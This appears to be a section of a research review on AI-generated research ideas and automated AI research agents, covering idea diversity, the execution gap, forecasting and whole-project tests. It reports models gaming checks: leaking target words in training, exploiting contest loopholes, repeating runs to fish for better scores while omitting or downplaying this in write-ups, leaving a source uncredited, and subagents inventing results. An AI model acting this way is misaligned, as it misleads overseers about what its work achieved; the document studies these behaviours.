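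Newer models can make the opposite mistake and make open questions sound partly settled. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, tested GPT-6 Astra on 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. The model correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Combining the model's own judgement with separate checks of the papers it cited raised that 8% to 95%. Models also recognised questions that other researchers had already answered, but Zyskind supplied the relevant papers in that test, so it did not measure whether models could find a hidden source.

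### A narrower range of ideas

Even if an idea has no published source, many other people or models might come up with it. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared the range of ideas from people and models that started from the same literature. They used 11,683 papers, about half from machine learning conferences and half from *Nature Communications*, which covers the natural sciences. The comparison had four steps:

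1. A language model summarised each paper's main idea as a motivation and a method.
2. It identified about six earlier works that had most directly shaped the idea, leaving out general background.
3. Nine other models each received the titles and abstracts of those earlier works, but not the paper itself, and proposed one new idea.
4. GPT-5.4-mini sorted all the ideas, human and machine, into seven kinds of motivation and seven kinds of method.

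A motivation might be an unexplained result, a missing measurement or a need to connect separate lines of work. Suppose the earlier works cover warm winters, parasites of algae and early blooms. The question in the human paper might be whether warm water kills a parasite that normally limits the algae. A typical idea from a language model would be a framework that combines climate, parasite and bloom data.

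Chen and colleagues measured the spread of ideas with normalised entropy:

H = −(Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ) / log₂ 7

Here pᵢ is the share of ideas in category *i*. The result is 1 if the ideas are evenly divided among the seven categories and 0 if they all fall into one. If half fall into one category and the rest are evenly divided among the other six, it is 0.82.

| | Human papers | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
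| **Motivation is to connect separate lines of work** | 12.1% | 47.1% to 64.2% |
| **Method is to combine or unify existing approaches** | 5.1% | 22.5% to 38.7% |
| **Spread of motivations** | 0.926 | 0.550 to 0.758 |
| **Spread of methods** | 0.920 | 0.723 to 0.879 |

In an analysis of two of the models, "integrate" was the main verb in 34.2% of one-sentence summaries of their ideas, compared with 2.4% for the human papers. People more often replaced one part of a method or separated two things that earlier work had treated as one. When the two models worked from the same literature, their ideas were more similar to each other than to the human idea.

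The task may have encouraged this pattern, because giving a model six papers and asking for one idea invites it to combine them. The original instructions also described the model as skilled at synthesising ideas. Chen and colleagues tried more neutral wording with two models, and connecting separate lines of work remained the most common motivation for both. This motivation became more common when the models worked from summaries of full papers instead of abstracts, and when they reasoned at length before answering. But every version started from a small set of papers, while the human authors could also draw on failed experiments, colleagues and long-standing interests.

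The human ideas also came from thousands of research teams, while each model is a single source. One scientist's ideas would probably cluster too, so the comparison is weak evidence that a model is narrower than an individual researcher. It is, however, the right comparison for predicting what would happen if thousands of researchers took their ideas from the same model.

Individual ideas can still be good when their range is narrow. According to the automatic scores, ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified a specific obstacle slightly more often than the human papers did, and used less generic language. The gap between people and models was smaller in the natural sciences than in machine learning.

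Giving a language model more information about the user may reduce repetition. In a pilot for *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), a small Claude model suggested one research direction to each of 24 researchers, based on their backgrounds. Twenty received a direction that nobody else got, but even in this very small group, two pairs of researchers received the same suggestion.

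### What newer models change

The strongest models in Chen and colleagues' comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, date from February 2026, and several of the others were much smaller. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Six models read seven new papers on language processing and proposed 415 follow-up experiments. To identify the obvious ones, Kanke had the same models list ten follow-ups to each paper without further reading. These lists contained 44% of the proposed experiments. For one paper, the four larger models all began with the same experiment, whether working alone or in teams.

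However, the models differed widely in how narrow their proposals were. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each proposed 42 experiments, out of about 70, that went beyond the paper and were not obvious, while Claude Fable 5.1 proposed seven. The study's reviewers, which were also language models, recommended larger follow-up studies more often for experiments from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, so the less obvious proposals were not always the most promising.

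*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) compared machine proposals with what researchers later published. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science, using only literature from before 2026. The ideas in papers from 2026 overlapped with the proposals only about 18% as much as they overlapped with one another. The models often found the same problems as the human researchers but rarely the same specific approaches, and generating many more proposals barely helped.

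In a blind review, experts rated proposals with no human counterpart the lowest, which suggests that these were not good ideas everyone else had missed. Machine proposals as a whole also scored below the published papers, with the largest gap in expected success. Such forecasts can be wrong in either direction. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) found that scores changed considerably once researchers had carried out the ideas.

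## What happens to those ideas when they are carried out?

The reviewers in the 2024 comparison read only proposals, so they had to guess whether each idea would work. Si and colleagues then had researchers carry out 43 of the ideas and asked experts to review the finished projects. Scores fell much further for the language model's ideas than for the experts' ideas, and the model's lead disappeared.

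### The execution study

Sixty-six researchers joined the study and 43 finished. Each named the topics they preferred, then received a random idea from one of those topics without knowing who or what had written it. Nineteen carried out an expert's idea and 24 carried out an idea from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One person left because the idea was too vague, and the others who left had personal reasons.

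The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a paper of at least four pages. They spent 103 hours on average and earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus. They could keep the project, and several later developed theirs into paper submissions. Si and colleagues let the researchers change details of the experiments but not the proposed method, and checked every change.

One expert proposed making a language model behave as if it had forgotten dangerous knowledge, without retraining it. The researcher who received this idea built a system from several copies of a model. One copy decides whether a question touches the forbidden subject, a second answers harmless questions, a third deflects the others, and a fourth checks the reply. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, the system lowered a small model's accuracy from 70.9% to 26.3%, close to the 25% expected from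 guessing. The model's accuracy on general knowledge fell only from 61.3% to 58.4%.

Fifty-eight experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. Each project received four or five reviews, and a review took 52.5 minutes on average.

### Scores before and after

The table gives average scores out of 10, counting each idea once. The "before" scores come from the 2024 reviews of the proposals, when reviewers could only predict effectiveness. The p-values are for the difference between the two changes, corrected for testing several measures.

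| | Experts' ideas, before → after | Change | Model's ideas, before → after | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Novelty** | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 | 0.025 |
| **Excitement** | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 | 0.001 |
| **Effectiveness** | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 → 4.12 | −1.88 | 0.003 |
| **Overall** | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 | 0.004 |

Neither group did well. On the review form, an overall score of 4 meant rejection from a major conference and a 3 meant a clear rejection. For effectiveness, a 5 meant mixed results and a 3 meant that the method was mostly on par with existing ones. The typical project therefore improved little or not at all on existing methods, whoever had proposed it.

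The final scores alone don't show which group's ideas were better. If each review counts separately, the experts' ideas scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness, overall quality and soundness (how well the experiments test the idea). If each idea counts once, none of the differences is significant. Si and colleagues, who presented the study at the ICLR conference in 2026, accept that it was too small to confirm a difference in final quality.

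### Why the falls are stronger evidence

Comparing how far scores fell gives a clearer result because it measures each idea against its own earlier score. If the model's 24 ideas happened to be a weak sample, their low final scores would make the model look worse than it is. But weak ideas should also have scored low as proposals, so subtracting one score from the other removes some of the bad luck. The experts' ideas act as a control. If the second group of reviewers were simply stricter, scores for both sets of ideas should have fallen by about the same amount.

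The overall scores show how the comparison works. Before execution, the model's ideas led by 5.38 − 4.60, or about 0.79 points. Afterwards, the experts' ideas led by 3.97 − 3.41, or about 0.56. The difference between the falls is the sum of the two:

(5.38 − 3.41) − (4.60 − 3.97) ≈ 0.79 + 0.56 = 1.35

More than half of this difference comes from the model's ideas losing their early lead. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that reviewers overrated the model's proposals relative to the experts', but much weaker evidence that the experts' ideas were better once carried out.

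Ideas that scored well as proposals were hardly more likely to score well as projects. The correlation between the two overall scores was 0.16 for the experts' ideas and −0.09 for the model's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Comparing the falls therefore does not remove variation in the quality of the ideas, although Si and colleagues say it does. The result is statistically clear mainly because 1.35 is a much larger difference than 0.56.

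Given these correlations, a laboratory that used such reviews to decide which proposals to fund would have done little better than choosing at random. Among the model's ideas, the more exciting reviewers found a proposal, the less exciting they tended to find the completed project (a correlation of −0.32), although with 24 ideas this could be chance.

### What execution exposed

Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that a proposal for reducing bias would make a solid paper if its experiments succeeded, but admitted that this was hard to predict. Once the projects had results, reviewers discussed them in almost every case. A reviewer of "Empathetic Cascading Networks", one of the model's ideas, pointed out that the method did not clearly improve on simply prompting a model to show empathy.

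Reviewers also noticed problems that they could have spotted in the proposals but had mostly missed. They criticised one of the model's ideas because it was compared only with the simplest alternatives, another because it used different measures from earlier work, and a third because it needed too much computing power. They also asked for more analysis of why a method worked and questioned whether results would carry over to other settings.

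The researchers who carried out the ideas found some faults before the reviewers did. They made an average of 2.9 changes to each expert's idea and 3.1 to each of the model's. Many changes were routine, such as replacing an outdated model or filling in the wording of a prompt, but others corrected faults. One of the model's proposals relied on a dataset that does not exist, and another relied on datasets that lacked the speaker information its experiment needed.

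The largest difference was in tests with human judges. Six of the model's ideas called for people to rate the output, and in every case the researcher used an automatic measure instead to save time and money. None of the experts' ideas needed this change. The proposal for one of the six, "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", included ratings by native speakers of several languages, which a reviewer praised as a possible major contribution. The finished project used a language model instead, and a reviewer complained that without human ratings it was hard to know whether the output had improved.

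The instructions had asked for projects that could be finished in three months, and the experts kept to that limit better than the model did, so removing an attractive part of the model's ideas was less unfair than it looks. When Si and colleagues repeated the analysis without the six ideas, the model's scores fell slightly more, and the differences between the groups remained significant on all four measures.

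### How far the result reaches

Some of the fall could be regression toward the mean, in which unusually high scores tend to be lower on a second measurement because luck contributed to the first. The usual cause is selecting ideas for their high scores. Nobody had done that here, but the 24 ideas from the model happened to start high. Their expected effectiveness was 6.00, compared with about 5.5 for all the model's ideas in the 2024 study. The 19 ideas from experts started at 4.83, below the 5.13 for all the experts' ideas in that study.

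One rough correction replaces the starting scores with averages from the full 2024 study, using the ideas that the model itself had ranked highest. This shrinks the difference between the drops in score from 1.83 to about 1.0 for effectiveness and from 1.35 to about 0.7 overall, but barely changes it for novelty. Luck in the first round could therefore explain nearly half of the effect on some measures, but probably not all of it.

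A good idea can also fail because someone carries it out badly, which *IdeaScientist* (2026), a paper on generating research ideas, raises as a general problem with judging ideas by their results. In Si and colleagues' study, the people with the model's ideas worked fewer hours on average (94, against 113 for the other group) but reported knowing their topics slightly better. Reviewers gave the two groups identical average scores for code quality and nearly identical ones for faithfulness to the original idea. Si and colleagues regard the remaining differences as normal for a small sample.

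There is also some direct evidence on how much an idea's results depend on who or what carries it out. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had two language models implement the same 66 ideas for improving or worsening machine learning programs. The two results were nearly the same for 58 of the ideas. The exceptions were mostly failed runs and ideas that left important choices open. A proposal for a three-month project leaves many more choices open than a single change to a program, so its results may depend more on who or what carries it out.

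All the ideas were still about prompting, and Si and colleagues say the result may not extend to ideas that need large-scale training or to other sciences. They add that the sample was too small for finer comparisons.

The model's age is a more serious limit, because the study can't show how current models' ideas would fare. The more recent comparison by Zhong and colleagues suggests that the weakness has persisted in some form. The gap between machine proposals and published papers was 20 points on expected success, but only 4 on presentation. But reviewers suspected 86% of the machine proposals of being AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers, and this suspicion may have affected the scores. Published papers are also a demanding standard, because researchers seldom publish ideas that failed.

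### Letting a model learn from results

If language models propose plausible ideas that don't work, one remedy is to run the experiments and show the models the results. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, describes a system built to do this at scale. One language model proposes ideas in ordinary language, and the same or another model turns each one into changes to an existing program. The system then runs the modified program on graphics processors and returns the score.

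The researchers set two problems, both drawn from the development of language models:

- **Pre-training:** Train a small language model from scratch until its error in predicting text falls to a fixed level, in as little time as possible.
- **Post-training:** Improve an existing model's accuracy on mathematics problems within a fixed time. The starting program used GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method in which a model answers each question several times and learns from the answers that beat the average.

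During development, models repeatedly changed the pre-training program in ways that let it see the words it was supposed to predict. To prevent this, the researchers locked the evaluation settings and made the program predict one word, or part of a word, at a time.

The first way of learning was evolutionary search. In the opening round, the model proposed 50 or 80 ideas, depending on the problem. In each later round, it received earlier ideas with their scores, combined the successful ones into new variants, and also proposed ideas meant to differ from everything tried so far. The split between the two kinds started even and gradually shifted towards variants.

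| | Starting program | Best after ten rounds of search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pre-training time (lower is better)** | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
| **Post-training accuracy (higher is better)** | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |

The human figure for post-training comes from the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment, and the search beat it by only 0.6 points after choosing among hundreds of ideas. On pre-training, specialists had worked on the problem for much longer in a public competition, and their best program was about nine times as fast as the one the search found.

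The winning post-training idea was also fairly modest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that the program worked better without two of GRPO's standard corrections, and then tuned the settings. It reached its best score in the second round. GPT-5 also levelled off early, and only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the search went on. In a separate test with GPT-5 on the pre-training problem, the search clearly outperformed generating the same number of ideas without feedback, so the model did use the results.

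### Why reinforcement learning favoured safe ideas

The second way of learning changes the model itself. Si and colleagues took Qwen3-30B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it to produce ideas that score well. In each round, the system carried out 128 or 256 of the model's ideas and adjusted the model to make ideas like the higher-scoring ones more likely. An idea whose program failed to run scored zero.

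The average score rose on both problems. In post-training, it rose from 25.3% to 34.3% after 40 rounds. That was still below the unmodified program's 48.0%, because failures counted as zero. But the best score in each round showed no upward trend, and in research the best idea usually matters more than the average one.

The training had this effect because it favored ideas with higher average scores. Suppose a bold idea has a one-in-ten chance of running and scoring 70%, and otherwise crashes and scores zero. Its average score is 7%. A trivial adjustment that always runs and scores 48% averages almost seven times as much, so the training reinforces proposing trivial adjustments, even though only the bold idea could beat the starting program.

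The model's behaviour fits this explanation. In the pre-training problem, 51 of its first 128 ideas were either to replace one method of rescaling the numbers inside the network with another or to average versions of the network saved during training. By the end, these two simple changes made up 119 of 128 ideas. The model also reasoned more briefly before answering. Ideas that followed long reasoning had failed to run more often, probably because they were more complicated, so the training discouraged long reasoning too. The plain-language summary of *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* describes the outcome as "safe, simple ideas".

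Si and colleagues tried showing the model its earlier results, rewarding longer reasoning and penalising similar ideas. They saw no clear gains in the first rounds and stopped these trials early, so the remedies may deserve a longer test. They also note that a more capable coding agent would carry out more of the ambitious ideas, making them less risky to propose. They did not check whether the best ideas from either method would help larger models or work on other data.

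In both experiments, people chose the problem, the starting program and the scoring measure. The search partly decided which lines of work to continue, but only by comparing results on that measure.

### Can models predict which ideas will work?

Carrying out every idea is expensive, so researchers have also tested whether language models can forecast the results. A model's general impression of an idea is a poor guide. *HindSight* (2026) compared machine-generated ideas with papers published later and found that ideas a language model had rated as more novel were less likely to match a later paper (a correlation of −0.29). This may be partly because a truly unusual idea should match fewer papers.

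Training on past results can make language models better at predicting which research ideas will work. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers and tested whether models could pick the one that had performed better. GPT-4.1 was right 51.9% of the time, about the same as guessing, even when it could search the literature. After training on 6,000 pairs, it was right 77% of the time on newer pairs. On 45 pairs about language processing, the trained model got 64.4% right, while the majority vote of five specialists got 48.9%. Counting only the best specialist on each topic raised the human score to 60%, two pairs fewer than the model.

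Wen and colleagues also tested the trained model on unpublished ideas from experts and from a language model, all of which researchers had carried out. The model predicted whether each idea would beat the existing method, and was right in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so this is weak evidence that the skill extends to new ideas.

Much smaller models can learn the same task. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a model with eight billion parameters on results from public leaderboards. It picked the better of two ideas 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. The researchers had excluded pairs with nearly equal results, which are the hardest to judge.

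Models have been too lenient when judging whether an experiment is well designed. In *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), twelve models judged 1,099 proposals reconstructed from conference submissions with the results removed. On average, the models approved 74% of the proposals whose original reviewers had found the work unsound. Those reviewers had seen the results, but the models also approved 65% of the proposals that experts rejected after seeing only the plan.

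Telling the models to reject anything that was not clearly strong cut their approval rate for weak proposals to 20%, but they then approved only 36% of the sound ones. GPT-5.4, the most accurate model under the ordinary instructions, rejected every sound proposal. Claude Opus 4.6 did better, rejecting 72% of the weak proposals and approving 66% of the sound ones.

Bansal and colleagues tested whether newer models could predict how much a particular change would raise or lower a program's score. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 proposed changes to programs for eight data science competitions, such as predicting taxi fares or identifying dog breeds. Five models then forecast the results of 269 of these changes. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting 82% of the time whether the score would improve or worsen. Its forecasts accounted for about half of the variation in the results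 (R² = 0.49), though it underestimated large effects.

Bansal and colleagues estimate how much this accuracy helps someone who can run only one of many candidate ideas. If forecasts and results follow a bell curve, choosing the idea with the best forecast improves on a random choice, on average, by √R² times as much as choosing the truly best idea would. For Claude Opus 5.5, that is √0.49, or 70% as much.

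That would make the forecasts useful for deciding which experiments to run first. But the models had more information than a reviewer of proposals does, because they saw the current program, its score and the exact code changes. The three strongest models were less accurate when they couldn't see the code changes. The researchers had also asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, so the test included more harmful changes than a normal project would.

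## What do independent tests of complete research projects show?

In 2026, two independent groups tested whether agents could go from a question to a finished paper or a new method. Both found that the agents could do the engineering but did not produce good research. Google reported that its own system, ScientistTwo, improved on published results for 86 of 107 problems. These findings are compatible, mainly because ScientistTwo started from finished papers and their code, but also because the tests measured success in different ways.

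### Four ways to judge machine research

A fixed metric, such as the time a program needs to train a model to a given accuracy, is easy to measure and scores every attempt the same way, but it can't show whether the question was worth asking. An agent can also improve its score in ways that defeat the metric's purpose. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to speed up the training of a small image-recognition program. Anthropic's Claude Fable found a real improvement that cut the record from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds, while two other models found none. It also exploited loopholes in the rules, so people had to regrade its solution to separate the real gain from the gains due to loopholes. In a similar contest with a small language model, the company Prime Intellect found large differences between models, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

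Blind peer review can assess open-ended research, but its decisions depend heavily on who the reviewers are. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment with two committees, and a similar one in 2014, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Both figures can be true because conferences reject most papers. If each committee accepts 24 papers out of 100, and 12 of those are the same, they disagree on 24 papers, and each rejects half of the papers the other accepted.

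Unreported failures are another problem. Machine-written papers are cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and announce only the ones accepted. If a weak paper has a one-in-five chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Sakana AI's workshop acceptance is more informative than most because the team disclosed its two unsuccessful submissions.

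Automated reviewers are fast and cheap, but they can be too lenient, like Sakana's. A system can also revise a paper until a particular reviewer approves it. And any reviewer who sees only the paper, human or machine, will miss some faults. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source AI scientist systems for problems such as test data leaking into training and selective reporting of results. These problems were much easier to detect from the logs and code than from the finished paper.

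Experts who have worked on the same question can judge an answer in the most depth, but doing so takes them days, so these tests are small. The experts may also prefer their own approach.

### Two unpublished questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used experts of this kind in what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the main question of an unpublished paper, so the agent could not look up the findings or remember them from training. The paper's authors then reviewed the agent's answer as if it were a conference submission.

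The questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026:

- **Personas:** Can researchers break down a language model's persona, its stable patterns of behaviour, into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training?
- **Drift detection:** How can a hospital, for example, tell that a model which makes predictions from tables of patient data has become less accurate because the patients have changed? The detector has to work before the true outcomes are known, ignore harmless changes, and exploit something specific to this type of model, called a prior-fitted network.

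The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, inside OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Each had internet access, $3,000 of credit for model use and separate credit for graphics processors. The researchers set a deadline of five days, then extended it to six. An agent could delegate work to copies of itself, called subagents. One subagent reviewed drafts without seeing anything else, and the agent could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

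People intervened three times. They fixed a bug in the scaffold, granted the extra day when both drafts fell short of the agents' own standard, and asked for clearer writing. The original authors then rejected both papers.

| | Personas | Drift detection |
|---|---|---|
| **Quality (out of 4)** | 2 | 1 |
| **Clarity (out of 4)** | 1 | 2 |
| **Significance (out of 4)** | 2 | 2 |
| **Originality (out of 4)** | 3 | 2 |
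| **Overall (out of 6)** | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| **Reviewer's confidence (out of 5)** | 4 | 5 |

The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and solved almost every technical problem themselves, including one that repeatedly crashed four rented machines. Nine of the eleven study collaborators who made a prediction about this in advance had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors.

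The original authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. In the personas paper, training a model on the style of a misaligned model, without the harmful content, did not lead it to behave harmfully in general. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, saw this result as potentially important.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their results. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case. Both agents also gave up attractive claims when experiments contradicted them.

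### Five recurring failures

Kirgis and colleagues identify five main causes of failure from the logs. One was poor judgement about what makes research publishable. The personas agent chose five traits by hand, including "formal" and "cheerful", and trained models on text typical of each. It then measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list associated with that trait. Africa pointed out that this is potentially circular, because training on such text makes those words more frequent even if the persona has not changed more deeply. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the prediction model, mostly on artificially altered data. When none of them helped, it concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed this paper, called the reasoning a kind of "proof by example".

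The agents also lacked creativity when their first ideas failed. Africa observed that the agent's hypotheses became less interesting as it discarded each one. The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the experts later raised, and the agents' own review subagents never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, whereas a researcher might have redesigned the experiments.

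Neither agent backtracked far enough. The drift-detection agent ruled out six approaches in its first fourteen hours. Instead of trying a seventh, it spent its remaining time, more than a hundred hours, on a paper about why such detectors don't work, which went through ten rounds of review and revision. It could have given the original question to a fresh subagent but did not. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they required a paper and gave the agents no option to report failure, which may have encouraged this behavior.

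Both agents managed their time and money badly. The personas agent used just over a third of its model budget and the other about 40%, though both could check their spending at any time. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models have learned from human writing how much a person can do in an hour, and so underestimate how much an agent can do.

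As the project went on, the agents increasingly ignored their instructions. They were supposed to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged that they had done enough. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods, but settled on the first after about five hours. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. One likely cause is that the scaffold compresses the agent's earlier text to save space, which can lose instructions.

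The study's many coauthors disagree about what causes these failures. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others blame faulty reasoning or a tendency to fixate on an early belief. The cause matters for predicting progress, because a better scaffold could more easily make an agent reconsider its beliefs than give it new ideas.

An earlier study found some similar weaknesses. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried four times to produce a machine learning paper with a chain of six agents. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth produced a paper accepted by Agents4Science, a venue for research written by AI. Their agents also lost track of context on long tasks and designed weak experiments. Unlike the agents in the shadow evaluations, they tended to declare success when an experiment had obviously failed.

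### How far two projects can be trusted

To check that the scaffold hadn't caused the earlier run's problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the drift-detection project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own coding agent, with the same budget and time limit. This agent used a real dataset in which conditions had changed, an improvement on the earlier run's mostly artificial data. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, largely on trying out hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it started writing. The experiments were again too small to support firm conclusions, and the paper made no new contribution.

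The repeat makes it less likely that the failures came from one model or one scaffold. It doesn't rule out that a better scaffold would do better, since the researchers spent less effort adapting Codex. The bug in OpenClaw also forced 14 restarts in the drift-detection project and five in the personas project, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time.

Two questions are a very small sample, and both reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own answers. Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", a side comment he said he would leave out of a formal review. A blind reviewer would not hold that against it. Still, the main criticisms concern faults any specialist could check, such as conclusions that did not follow from the experiments, and the AI reviewers had raised many of the same points.

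Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably. Their doubts could have influenced how the team designed the test and read the logs. The team released most of the underlying material so that others could check their interpretation. They also asked twelve collaborators for forecasts before the results were known. The median forecast gave the agents a 30% chance of at least a weak accept, so rejection was expected and should change few people's minds by itself.

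The study also lacks a human comparison under the same conditions. The original authors took months and used far more computing time. A good researcher new to the question might also fail to write a conference paper in six days, but would probably not stop early with most of the budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Other tests give some reason to expect better results. On *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a set of AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 has since chosen experiments more efficiently than human experts. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI judged Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra by the standards it applies to its own staff, and they scored 65% on average. The Epoch tasks included planning research projects, but they were separate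 pieces of work, and none required an agent to rescue a failing project.

### Epoch AI's test of invention

Epoch AI has also tested newer models on a whole project. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the models had to invent a post-training method for improving an existing language model. Epoch AI compared their work with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

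GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 GPU hours and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access. The test used a fixed metric, and people checked where any improvement came from.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of time and excluded gains that broke the spirit of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

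Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. This works because scores vary randomly between runs. If a method's score typically varies by one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even when the method does nothing. Fable 5 wrote in its log that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its repeats at all in its write-up.

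This differs from the honesty that Kirgis and colleagues observed. Both the models and the incentives were different. In the shadow evaluations, an agent could report a negative result and still hand in a complete paper, whereas Epoch AI had asked for a higher score. Two small studies aren't enough to show which difference matters more.

Newer models, released during the test, were probably trained on text that included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, using a method derived from a partial version of SDPO. It did not credit SDPO, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several bad results. The older Fable 5 also fell short of the original result when the researchers gave it the paper. These trials don't measure invention, but they show that the models had trouble carrying out a known idea, in addition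 to thinking of one.

The standard was high because SDPO is a published success, and most ideas people try don't work as well. The comparison covers only one invention and doesn't show what a typical researcher would have achieved with the same resources. Fable 5 may also have been handicapped, since Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Even so, Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better on the task than models from a year earlier would have.

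### ScientistTwo

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports much more favourable results for the system of the same name. The researchers gave it the problem and code from each of 107 papers accepted at leading machine learning conferences. It had to beat each paper's method and write a new paper about the improvement. Most of the researchers work at Google, so this is a developer's test of its own system.

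A fixed program directs the work:

1. Agents list the weaknesses of the published method, propose ideas to overcome them and rank the ideas by novelty.
2. A coding agent reproduces the published method on a small part of the data and tests the top ideas against it. The system drops poor ideas, tunes promising ones and tries the successful ones on all the data.
3. In later rounds, another agent develops new ideas from the successes and failures so far. The system also adds ideas from the original list that it hasn't tried.
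4. Once it has enough successes or reaches a limit, the system picks the best idea. It then removes parts of the method one at a time to see which ones help. If no idea has worked, the project ends without a paper.
5. The system writes a paper and sends it to ScholarPeer, an automated reviewer. If the score is below 8 out of 10, it runs further experiments to answer the criticisms and revises the paper.
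6. A final reviewing agent accepts the paper or asks for changes to the idea itself.

ScientistTwo beat the published method on 86 of the 107 problems. The average improvement was 25.2%, but the median was 7.7%, so a few very large gains account for much of the average. One of the system's showcase papers forecasts time series, such as electricity use, by looking up similar stretches of past data. The published method treats each stretch as a single block. ScientistTwo's version separates slow trends from short-term fluctuations and learns how much weight to give each. This reduced the average squared error across seven datasets from 0.1940 to 0.1892, or about 2.5%, though the error rose slightly on one of them.

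Small gains like this could be partly luck, because the system tests many ideas and uses the benchmark results to choose the one it reports. Human researchers often do the same. The team audited 49 projects and found the reported scores reproducible in all of them, which rules out invented numbers but not this kind of selection.

### How good are the ScientistTwo papers?

Nam and colleagues scored the papers mainly with two automated reviewers, ScholarPeer and the Stanford Agentic Reviewer. The Stanford scores are better evidence because the system had revised its work to improve its ScholarPeer reviews but did not use the Stanford reviewer during development. The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

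| Source of the problem | Original papers: score, accepted | ScientistTwo's papers: score, accepted | Problems without a paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NeurIPS 2025** | 5.5, 29 of 38 | 5.6, 25 of 33 | 5 |
| **ICLR 2026** | 5.2, 3 of 5 | 5.4, 3 of 4 | 1 |
| **ICML 2026 spotlights** | 6.1, 62 of 64 | 5.7, 34 of 49 | 15 |

On the problems it solved, ScientistTwo's papers scored about the same as ordinary conference papers and below spotlights, which a conference selects as among its best. Across all 107 problems, it produced a paper that the reviewer would accept 58% of the time, compared with 88% for the original papers.

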